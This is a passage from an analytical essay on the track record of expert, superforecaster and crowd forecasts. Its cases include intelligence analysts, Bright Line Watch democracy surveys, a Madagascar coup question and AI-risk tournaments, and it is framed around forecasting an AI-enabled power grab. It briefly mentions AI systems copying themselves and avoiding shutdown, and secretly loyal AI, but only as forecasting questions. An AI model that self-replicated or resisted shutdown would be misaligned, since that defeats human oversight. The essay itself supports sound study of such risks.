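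In another experiment, Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Across 280 such questions, the typical total was 110%, so officials tended to give too high a probability to whichever claim they were asked about. A panel asked only how likely a power grab is could make the same error.

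Correcting a panel's answer with Friedman's figures would be a mistake, though. He advises officials who think something unlikely to treat the chance as closer to 40% than to 10%, because the statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time. That suggests the survey contained few very improbable statements, so its results don't justify raising a 4% estimate for a power grab to 30% or 40%.

Social scientists haven't done much better on the trends they study. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) ran two tournaments that supplied past data and asked for monthly forecasts over a year on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical mean, or than the combined forecasts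 of 802 members of the public. Social scientists with expertise in the subject did better, as did those who relied on past data and simple models.

### What the tournaments added

The US intelligence community's forecasting tournament was an attempt to find out how good forecasts could get. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led, beat four other research teams. It recruited more than 2,000 volunteers and randomly assigned them to different working conditions, so its results show fairly well what made a difference. Tetlock and colleagues give these estimates:

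| What the project did | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| Selection: recruiting and keeping better forecasters | 10% over other teams' forecasters |
| Training: teaching people to use base rates and avoid common biases | 10% over no training |
| Teaming: having people work in teams or prediction markets | 10% over working alone |
| Aggregation: combining forecasts with a better formula | 35% over a plain average |

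The percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The project's best method, which combined everything, was about 60% more accurate than the plain average of forecasts from untrained volunteers who worked alone. The training took only about an hour.

The largest gain came from arithmetic that the forecasters never saw. The project's formula combined their probabilities and pushed the result away from 50%, which statisticians call extremising. Each forecaster has only part of the available information and sensibly hedges. If several people with different information all say 70%, the evidence taken together probably supports more than 70%. Mandel and Barnes used a formula of this kind to correct the Canadian analysts' underconfidence:

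*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ),

where *f* is the original probability, *t* is the new one and *a* sets the strength of the push. The best value for the analysts was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 10% into 0.8%.

If the organisers applied the same formula to a panel's 4% probability of a power grab, they would announce 0.09%, a more than fortyfold cut based on a pattern in forecasts about the Middle East and Africa. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

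The project also put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams each year and called them superforecasters. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average the following year, as they should have if the forecasters had mostly been lucky. In the second year, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts easily beat the accuracy target that the sponsor had set for the fourth year. The flattering label and talented teammates may explain some of this, since nobody had yet tested how ordinary forecasters would do with the same treatment. But *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, gives separate evidence that the skill is real. It reports that people's accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time, and that the better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds.

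The evidence that superforecasters beat specialists is much weaker. The 60% figure compares the project with untrained volunteers. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) mention that the tournament's best methods were reportedly more accurate than the intelligence community, but their source is a *Washington Post* column. They also say that the project's best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts, which is a tie at best because the two groups forecast different questions.

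A fair test would give both groups the same questions at the same time and score everyone's probabilities. Intelligence reports seldom state probabilities as numbers, so someone has to guess what an analyst meant by "could" or "might". For now it seems safe to say that good generalists can match specialists on political questions that resolve within about a year. This fits Tetlock's earlier finding that specialists did no better than professionals from other fields.

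### Why the records disagree

Tetlock and Mellers doubt that the Canadian results contradict the ones in *Expert Political Judgment*, because the forecasters worked under such different conditions.

| Forecasters | Horizon | Who chose what to forecast | Consequence of a bad forecast | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | Mostly 1 to 5 years | The researcher | None, since Tetlock promised anonymity | Overconfident |
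| Canadian analysts | 96% under a year | The analysts | Having to defend it to managers | Underconfident |
| Friedman's officials | Mostly current facts | The researcher | A disappointing personal report | Very overconfident |
| Good Judgment Project | Similar to the Canadians' | The sponsor | A worse score in a competition | Slightly overconfident |

Differences in forecast horizon probably explain much of the difference between these studies' results. Tetlock's experts did worst on long-range forecasts, often of five years or more, whereas 59% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months. The Canadian forecasts beyond six months were about as good as the shorter ones, but hardly any went beyond a year. Horizon can't be the whole explanation, because Friedman's officials were badly overconfident about the present.

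The difficulty of the forecasts is harder to judge. Tetlock and Mellers draw a comparison with forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it rarely changes, and in St Louis, where it often does. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many were easy. The base-rate benchmark of 0.240 doesn't rule this out, because easy forecasts can be about events that obviously will happen or events that obviously won't. A list split equally between the two has a base rate of 50%, though anyone could get a perfect score on it. But Mandel and Barnes found in their follow-up that the analysts' most prominent judgments were as accurate as the rest, and concluded that easy topics weren't the main reason for the good results.

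The analysts also had to defend their forecasts to managers, who reviewed every one. Mandel and Barnes think this made the analysts careful, and note that underconfidence was greatest on the harder and more important questions, where a mistake would have been most serious. If they are right, Delphi and IDEA lose this incentive by keeping final answers anonymous. A panel could still hide members' answers from each other while having each member defend theirs to the organisers or agree to later publication under their own name.

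Feedback helps in other professions. Weather forecasters and bridge players learn quickly and repeatedly whether they were right, and both are very well calibrated. Feedback explains the Canadian results less well, because the analysts got comments from managers and colleagues but no systematic scores. A panel on power grabs will get no feedback on its main question and will have a long horizon, so its situation will be more like that of Tetlock's experts than that of the Canadians. The organisers can at least score the members on calibration questions and tell them the results before they answer the main question.

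### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few forecasters to look much further ahead and estimate the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters did the same for 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and his coauthors scored the answers after the last deadline passed in 2022.

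The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 (4 of them proliferation experts) and 34 in 1997 (11 of them experts on proliferation and 9 on borders). They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

| | Nuclear proliferation | Border change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Brier score of experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
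| Brier score of the other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Brier score for always stating the overall base rate | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |

Expertise clearly helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation. Experts overestimated the risk less than other forecasters did, although Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that specialists would exaggerate a danger their jobs depend on. When experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

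Expertise didn't improve forecasts of border changes. Both groups beat the base rate by similar margins, and their probabilities were too low on average. Errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation.

The proliferation result is weaker than its significance test suggests. The test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. An expert who thought those three likely to do so and all the others unlikely would have scored very well. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they present the study as a reason for further work.

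If the difference is real, a likely explanation is that building a nuclear bomb takes years of visible preparation, so a specialist who understands centrifuges and enriched uranium can see which countries are close. Borders depend more on wars, bargains and collapsing governments, and nobody can predict from their history when the next one will move. An AI-enabled power grab resembles both. Experts could track who controls the most capable AI systems and how far an army has automated, much as they track reactors. But whether anyone then tries to seize power, and whether others stop them, seem harder to predict, as border changes are.

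The forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

An expert who gives a power grab a 5% chance in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay the same, should therefore give it about a 23% chance over 25 years. Forecasters who started at 10% or more usually raised their later estimates by less than the formula requires, although proliferation experts came closest. A panel could ask experts for probabilities over several periods and follow up on any that barely rise with time. The expert may have made a mistake, or may expect the danger to pass.

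The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Proliferation experts put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, compared with 13% and 18% for the other forecasters. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better, with 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear attack had occurred before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73.

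The experts' better record doesn't help much with the longer forecasts either, because the two groups nearly agreed on them. They put the chance of nuclear use within 100 years at 40% and 42%, and nobody can finish scoring those forecasts until 2097.

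## Forecasts of democratic breakdown compared with what happened

Forecasts about American democracy are more relevant to a power grab than forecasts about nuclear weapons or borders, and many of their outcomes are already known. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors democratic practices in the United States, has asked other political scientists since 2018 how likely various threats to democracy are. Andrew Little worked with the group to score the answers from four surveys, and reported the results in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*.

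The researchers judged 73 of the 82 events in the surveys to be clearly bad for democracy, such as a disputed election leading to violence that kills more than ten people. The outcomes of 69 of these were known, and each of the 69 had an average of 254 expert forecasts. Experts gave these events an average probability of about 45%, but only 22% happened. The gap was widest in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

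The exaggeration wasn't the same at every level of probability:

| Probability an expert gave | How often the events happened |
|---|---|
| Under 10% (5% on average) | 3% |
| 40–50% | Less than 25% |
| Over 90% | 61% |

Officials in Friedman's study were about as overconfident as the political scientists when they said 90%, but the political scientists did far better with low probabilities. This difference may be due more to the two lists of questions than to the two groups of people.

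Little also looked at the median forecast for each event. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened (a prosecutor indicted President Biden's son Hunter before the end of 2023), compared with 13 of the 16 events with a median above 75%. If 22% of the 69 events happened, or about 15, then only about one of the 13 events that the experts as a group considered moderately likely, with medians from 50% to 75%, did.

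### Which experts were most pessimistic

Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, but they still overstated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Their average squared error was a little under 0.2. Specialists in international relations, political theory and comparative politics did somewhat worse. Respondents from other subfields, or from outside political science, did worst, and barely beat the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%.

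Little also divided the experts into four groups by how they rated US democracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The quarter who gave the lowest ratings made the most pessimistic forecasts, which were only slightly more accurate than guessing 50% every time. The other three groups did better. Experts who had completed ten or more surveys were more accurate than those who had completed one or two, either because they had learned from taking part or because careful people are more likely to keep answering surveys.

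Most of the bad events in this sample didn't happen, so optimists will look skilled whether or not they know more. Their record here is therefore weak grounds for filling a power-grab panel with Americanists who think well of American democracy. The proliferation experts in Tetlock's study had the same advantage when they gave low odds of nuclear use and no one used a nuclear weapon.

### A stricter benchmark

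Little's benchmark for the forecasts was the Brier score for always answering 50%, which is 0.25. Always answering with the base rate is a harder test. With a base rate of 22%, it gives a score of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Always 22% | 0.17 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
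| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

The typical individual therefore did worse than someone who gave every event a 22% chance, and the median forecast of about 250 political scientists only matched that person's accuracy. Nobody knew the 22% figure in advance, but a forecaster who assumed that most alarming events don't happen would have come close.

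Little reports that individual forecasts cut the error by 13% relative to chance, and that corrected medians cut it by 57%. These percentages don't fit a chance benchmark of 0.25. The individual forecasts' score of 0.20 is 20% below 0.25, and rounding doesn't explain the mismatch, because even 0.205, the highest score that rounds to 0.20, is 18% below it. A benchmark of about 0.23 would produce both percentages, but Little doesn't mention one. Individual experts do worse than the base rate with either benchmark.

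The corrected median's Brier score of 0.10 is much more impressive. To get it, Little fitted a smooth curve relating the experts' medians to how often the events happened, then used it to adjust new medians. A median of 70% becomes 41%, and 50% becomes 14%. The correction works because the experts were good at telling more likely events from less likely ones. The corrected median has little miscalibration left, so its 0.07 advantage over the base rate comes almost entirely from this discrimination. The uncorrected median ranks the events in much the same order and discriminates about as well, but the experts' pessimism worsens its score enough to cancel the benefit.

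But the lead is probably smaller than 0.07 on new questions, because Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events he scored it on. Cooke's performance weights lost much of their advantage when Colson and Cooke tested them on questions not used to set them, and a flexible curve can lose its advantage the same way.

The events are also correlated, as Little acknowledges, so there are far fewer than 69 independent tests. In October 2024, for example, the experts thought it at least 75% likely that Donald Trump would attack the shift towards Democrats as officials counted mail ballots, and equally likely that he would encourage violence or intimidation during the voting or the count. Trump won, his opponent quickly conceded, and neither event happened. If he had narrowly lost, several of the bad events might have happened together, and the experts would look much less pessimistic.

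Little couldn't test whether the bias is specific to democracy, because the surveys asked about only nine neutral events. Political scientists may instead exaggerate the chance of anything a questionnaire mentions, as Friedman's officials did. That would need a different remedy, because asking some panelists a question and the rest its opposite would reveal a habit of agreeing with the question but wouldn't correct pessimism about democracy.

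For a power grab, the low end of the curve matters most, but it has the least data. One event in 40 is a rate of 2.5%, but even if the 40 events were independent, that count would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 13%. The correction is therefore good reason to distrust a median of 50%, but it is too imprecise to determine whether a median of 4% should be 1%.

### Forecasts since the study

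The correction should be tested on events that were not used to create it, and Bright Line Watch has collected forecasts that could serve this purpose. Its *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024) reports a survey of 539 political scientists taken just after the November election. Nobody seems to have published a scoring of these forecasts, but some of the outcomes are clear.

The experts were right about the events they thought most likely. Their median forecast was a 98% chance that the administration would suspend at least one prosecution connected with the 2020 election or the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, and Trump soon pardoned nearly everyone charged over the attack. They gave a 90% chance that the Justice Department would drop each of its two cases against him, and it dropped both within weeks. They gave a 50% chance that the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the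 chamber's rules, would be removed by the end of June 2025. Elizabeth MacDonough kept the job, so the corrected forecast of 14% was much closer to the outcome.

Most of the other questions had no deadline before the end of Trump's term, so nobody can count those forecasts as wrong until January 2029. Some questions are also vague. The experts gave a 75% chance that the administration would direct the Justice Department to investigate Joe Biden or "another leading Democrat". Trump later used social media to tell his attorney general to prosecute his political enemies, and whether this counts depends on who qualifies as a leading Democrat.

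In February 2025, Bright Line Watch began putting its questions to forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores users' predictions and offers prizes, as well as to experts. Both groups saw the same background information and resolution criteria. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) shows that the experts gave much higher probabilities to most of the alarming events. They put the chance that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use the army inside the country, at 51% by the end of the year, compared with 20% on Metaculus. For Trump using his constitutional power to adjourn Congress, the figures were 40% and 8%. Neither happened in 2025. Several of the experts' medians were close to 50%, an answer people often give when they don't know.

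After Bright Line Watch corrected the experts' forecasts, they had a correlation of 0.66 with the Metaculus forecasts. The two largest remaining gaps were on events that Metaculus forecasters considered more likely, and both happened. The Senate confirmed Kash Patel as director of the FBI, and at least one chamber of Congress passed new limits on voting or registration. The correction improved the forecasts of dramatic events but worsened some forecasts of fairly ordinary ones.

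A larger set of forecasts comes from September 2025, when 703 political scientists answered questions about 2025 and 2026. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025) compares their corrected medians with Metaculus. These are the five events for which it discusses both numbers, with their status in August 2026:

| Event by the end of 2026 | Experts, corrected | Metaculus | Happened by August 2026? |
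|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department overrides normal procedures to pursue a critic of the president | 41% | 67% | Yes |
| Government seeks to revoke a naturalised American's citizenship for later conduct | 53% | 60% | Yes |
| Official directs federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 53% | 63% | No |
| Administration alters or delays major economic data | 65% | 59% | No |
| US authorities send a current or former citizen to a prison abroad | 41% | 23% | No |

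If the last three events still haven't happened when the year ends, the average squared error will be 0.29 for the experts' corrected forecasts and 0.21 for Metaculus. The corrected forecasts would then do worse on these five events than answering 50% every time, which gives an error of 0.25. But five events are very few, and the report chose them because the two groups strongly agreed or disagreed about them. The corrected forecasts look better on two other events. The experts had originally given a 65% chance that the Insurrection Act would be invoked and a 50% chance that habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, would be suspended. The correction cut these to 30% and 14%, and neither event had happened by August 2026. Including them lowers the corrected forecasts' error to 0.22.

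### The US Democracy Threat Index

These questions belong to the US Democracy Threat Index, which Bright Line Watch and Metaculus built so that people could compare the experts' forecasts with other forecasters' and with the outcomes. The index is the average probability across 39 questions on subjects such as elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Each is about whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period. The prize pool is $10,000, of which $2,500 depends on forecasts at the time of Bright Line Watch's surveys (Metaculus, 2025).

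By August 2026, 11 of the 37 questions still in use for 2025–2026 had resolved as "yes", according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Four had done so before the index opened in December 2025. The seven since then include the five that forecasters had rated most likely and two that they had put at 13% and 7%. Questions can rarely resolve as "no" before the period ends, so the whole list can't be scored fairly until 2027.

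The 13% and 7% forecasts were wrong because the forecasters missed events that had already happened. The 7% was the probability that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed to run for Congress in January 2026, soon enough after leaving active duty to count. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, found her filing and gave the event 100% and 99%. FutureSearch also found the government contract that settled the question at 13%.

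Much of the disagreement between people and AI systems is about whether something has already happened. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026, but 0.88 for the same kinds of event in 2027–2028, which cannot have happened yet. One question was whether any state would drop a law that protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them. The Metaculus forecast was 3% and Preseen's was 98%, because Preseen counted a past event as already meeting the criteria.

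Even careful organisers write flawed questions. Metaculus cancelled one about mergers after realising that it misdescribed the government's role and required information that wasn't public. It mistakenly resolved another, about military deployments in cities, as "yes", then cancelled and relaunched it. A question about secretly loyal AI systems would be much harder to resolve than these, which concerned public acts by a government under close press scrutiny.

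Critics have also objected to who picks the questions. One commenter on the announcement described Bright Line Watch as a group of left-wing academics who had listed what they feared from one administration and left out anything that would look bad for the previous one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* likewise treats the choice of questions as a possible source of bias. Metaculus replied that the group had criticised the Biden administration too, and that the index exists partly to check the group's experts. Anyone can still score the individual forecasts from a biased list, but the average of the 39 probabilities is hard to interpret. If organisers choose events because they are alarming, few of them may happen, and experts who give middling probabilities will look pessimistic.

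The July 2026 survey separated attempts from successes, which would also be useful in forecasting a power grab. The 568 experts estimated how likely each of six events was, and then what would follow if it happened. If a president announced a suspension of habeas corpus, they saw a 60% chance that it would take effect for at least a day. If the Justice Department targeted a high-profile Democrat, they expected charges in 79% of cases but a conviction by 2030 in only 7%. Bright Line Watch thinks these conditional forecasts are probably also too pessimistic, but has no past results to correct them with.

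The same survey includes the closest figure to a probability of a power grab. Experts divided 100% among four descriptions of the American political system in 2032, and gave an average of 8% to one in which nobody can vote out those in power and they face no real checks. People given four options may start from 25% each. If the experts gave equal shares a tenth of the weight in their answers, their 8% would reflect a belief of about 6%, and if they gave them a fifth, just under 4%. The past scores can't be used to tell which figure is right, because the United States has not had such a system since the surveys began.

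Betting markets, an alternative to expert forecasts, have trouble pricing distant and unlikely events, as commenters on the forum post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) explain. Suppose a market prices an event at 5% and a trader is sure that the true chance is 1%. To earn 5 cents, the trader has to tie up 95 cents for, say, four years. That is about 1.3% a year, less than many safe investments pay, so the price stays too high. Metaculus avoids this problem because its forecasters don't have to stake money.

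### A crowd forecast of a coup

Coups are more clear-cut events to forecast. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa in the next six months?* (2025) received 463 forecasts from 69 people between April and October 2025. The crowd's final probability was 28%. In October an elite military unit seized power in Madagascar after the president fled, and the question resolved as "yes".

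Under the rules, a leader who refuses to leave after losing a fair election counts as staging a coup, but one who weakens democracy by changing the constitution doesn't. Popular uprisings don't count either, so Madagascar qualified only because soldiers took over.

A forecast of 28% for something that happened has a squared error of 0.52, about twice that of a 50% forecast. Events that a perfectly calibrated crowd puts at 28% still happen 28% of the time, so one coup doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The crowd had some reason to go higher, because the question's background lists nine African coups since 2020. If they had come at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in any six months would have been about 58%. But the most recent had been in Gabon in August 2023, so the crowd may reasonably have thought that the run of coups had ended.

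The coup in Madagascar is modest evidence for 58% over 28%. Someone who had thought the two probabilities equally likely to be right should now put about two-thirds on 58%. Telling them apart reliably would take around 15 six-month periods, or seven and a half years, even for a question about a whole continent with frequent coups. A single power grab would discredit a forecaster who had said 0.01%, but it would be only weak evidence for a forecaster who had said 10% over one who had said 5%.

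### Whether pessimism also biases ratings of democracy

Political scientists also supply much of the data on how democratic each country is. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, and similar projects ask experts to rate countries, and the ratings have fallen in recent years. Before the forecasting study, Little and Meng argued that the decline may partly reflect experts becoming more pessimistic rather than countries becoming less democratic. If so, base rates of democratic breakdown that rely on these ratings would be too high.

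The forecasts give this argument some support, because they show that political scientists can be far too pessimistic about a prominent country and that the pessimists rate its democracy lower. Experts overall gave the United States an average of 65 out of 100, while those whose forecasts were neither pessimistic nor optimistic gave it 70. But a constant five-point bias would lower every year's rating equally and create no decline. Little and Meng's explanation works only if the bias grew, and Little says the forecasts can't test this because the questions changed from survey to survey.

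Other political scientists disagree with Little and Meng. Knutsen and colleagues argue that using specialists on each country may reduce the bias, which fits the finding that Americanists were the least pessimistic about America. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues found no signs of the suggested bias in 19 waves of Bright Line Watch surveys. Those surveys concern American democracy, so the result may not hold for experts who rate other countries.

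Later ratings also moved in both directions, which is hard to explain by gradually growing pessimism. The experts' average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 the following February. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that it reached 60 around the end of 2025, above the forecasts of 50 from Metaculus and 52 from the AI forecaster Mantic. It dropped to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, and was back at 60 by July. The experts were evidently reacting to events, though perhaps too strongly.

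V-Dem's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies, with U.S. Decline “Unprecedented”* (2026) also reports a sharp fall for 2025. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, since V-Dem also relies on expert judgments, and its experts may share the mood of those who answer Bright Line Watch. A power-grab panel would have the same problem if it used such a rating to resolve its forecasts, because the same kind of people would make the forecasts and judge whether they had come true. If both groups became gloomier, the forecasts could look accurate even if the country hadn't changed.

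## The record of AI researchers and superforecasters on AI

Political scientists predicted more bad events in American politics than happened, whereas people who forecast AI have mostly underestimated its progress. AI forecasters also disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, and months of argument have hardly brought their views closer together.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

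*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other risks. The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

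As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in groups of their own kind, and finally in groups that mixed experts with superforecasters, revising as they went. Most spent dozens of hours on it. The institute gave prizes for good written reasons, and for dates after 2030 it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI:

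| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humans die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 humans left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Both questions are defined by the number of deaths, so a power grab that killed few people would not qualify as either event. A panel on power grabs can learn from how these forecasters behaved, but it can't use their forecasts.

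The experts expected advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters did, but this explains little of the gap between their forecasts. In the post-tournament survey, assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Agreeing on the arrival date therefore cuts the difference only from about ninefold to sixfold.

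Some of the gap probably comes from differences between forecasters that aren't specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates of AI risk tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks too. They may see the world as more fragile, or they may be less comfortable giving very low probabilities.

### Four months without agreement

Delphi panels usually converge within two or three rounds, but in four months of the tournament, neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, since two careful people who share what they know should end up closer together. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about dates so distant that nobody will catch their mistakes. In support,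 they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

The first of those findings also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable should give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to excuse, because the participants had months to learn what the others thought.

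Participants also blamed the working conditions. In comments on the announcement, one said that the experts and superforecasters met only after months of work, when effort was flagging and nobody had to post on the forum any more. Another said they often waited more than a week for feedback from their teammates, whom they described as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". One commenter put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Anonymity protects a panel from domineering members, as Dalkey hoped, but it may also make people less interested in persuading each other.

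### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports on its 22 participants, 11 sceptical and 11 concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, writing and video calls over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

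The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the arguments weren't the reason. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

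A person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible answer to such a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a sceptic who says 0.1% would move to 10% after seeing a particular test result. The sceptic can't give that result more than a 1% chance, because 1% of 10% is 0.1%. Sceptics can therefore name evidence that would persuade them and still be nearly sure they will never see it.

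Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people argue about constantly, turned out to be weak cruxes. The concerned group cared more about whether research on making AI safe would succeed. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Most of the disagreement was about the longer run, and some of the medians are surprising:

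| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years (extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being) | 30% | 40% |

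The two groups agree that powerful AI is coming and that it could well end badly, but their dates for humans losing control of the future are four centuries apart. The institute traced this gap partly to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that when a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrives, it has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics mostly didn't.

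Commenters on the report disagreed about whether that last difference is a flaw. One argued that the concerned group has no choice, since sceptics can point to history while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters strongly suggests it is too weak. The same dispute would come up on a power-grab panel, where one side can cite the record of past coups and the other has to argue that AI makes that record misleading.

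But only some of the sceptics' reasons apply to power grabs. The institute lists four main disagreements: how soon AI will far exceed humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will stay difficult, and how well society will respond. In a power grab, human plotters supply the goal, and they don't need to kill everyone. A sceptic could therefore give a probability of 0.12% to an AI catastrophe and 5% to a power grab without contradicting themselves. The disagreement about society's response remains, and it probably matters more for a power grab than for extinction.

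### The tournament forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, and the researchers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. A companion post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

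| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four results in the table are far from independent, because the same burst of progress in language models lies behind all of them. Counted as one event, with the typical ratio of the four, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a little less than 3 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should then put about 74% on the experts' view. If the results were independent, the four ratios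 would multiply to about 65 to 1.

The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, but there they were further from the truth, so their better record on AI doesn't show that experts are generally better at forecasting technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The AI experts may have been more accurate because experts expect fast progress in their own field and AI did progress fast.

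According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised contests in 2021 and 2022 to predict benchmark scores. Forecasters underestimated progress both times, and experts underestimated it even more.

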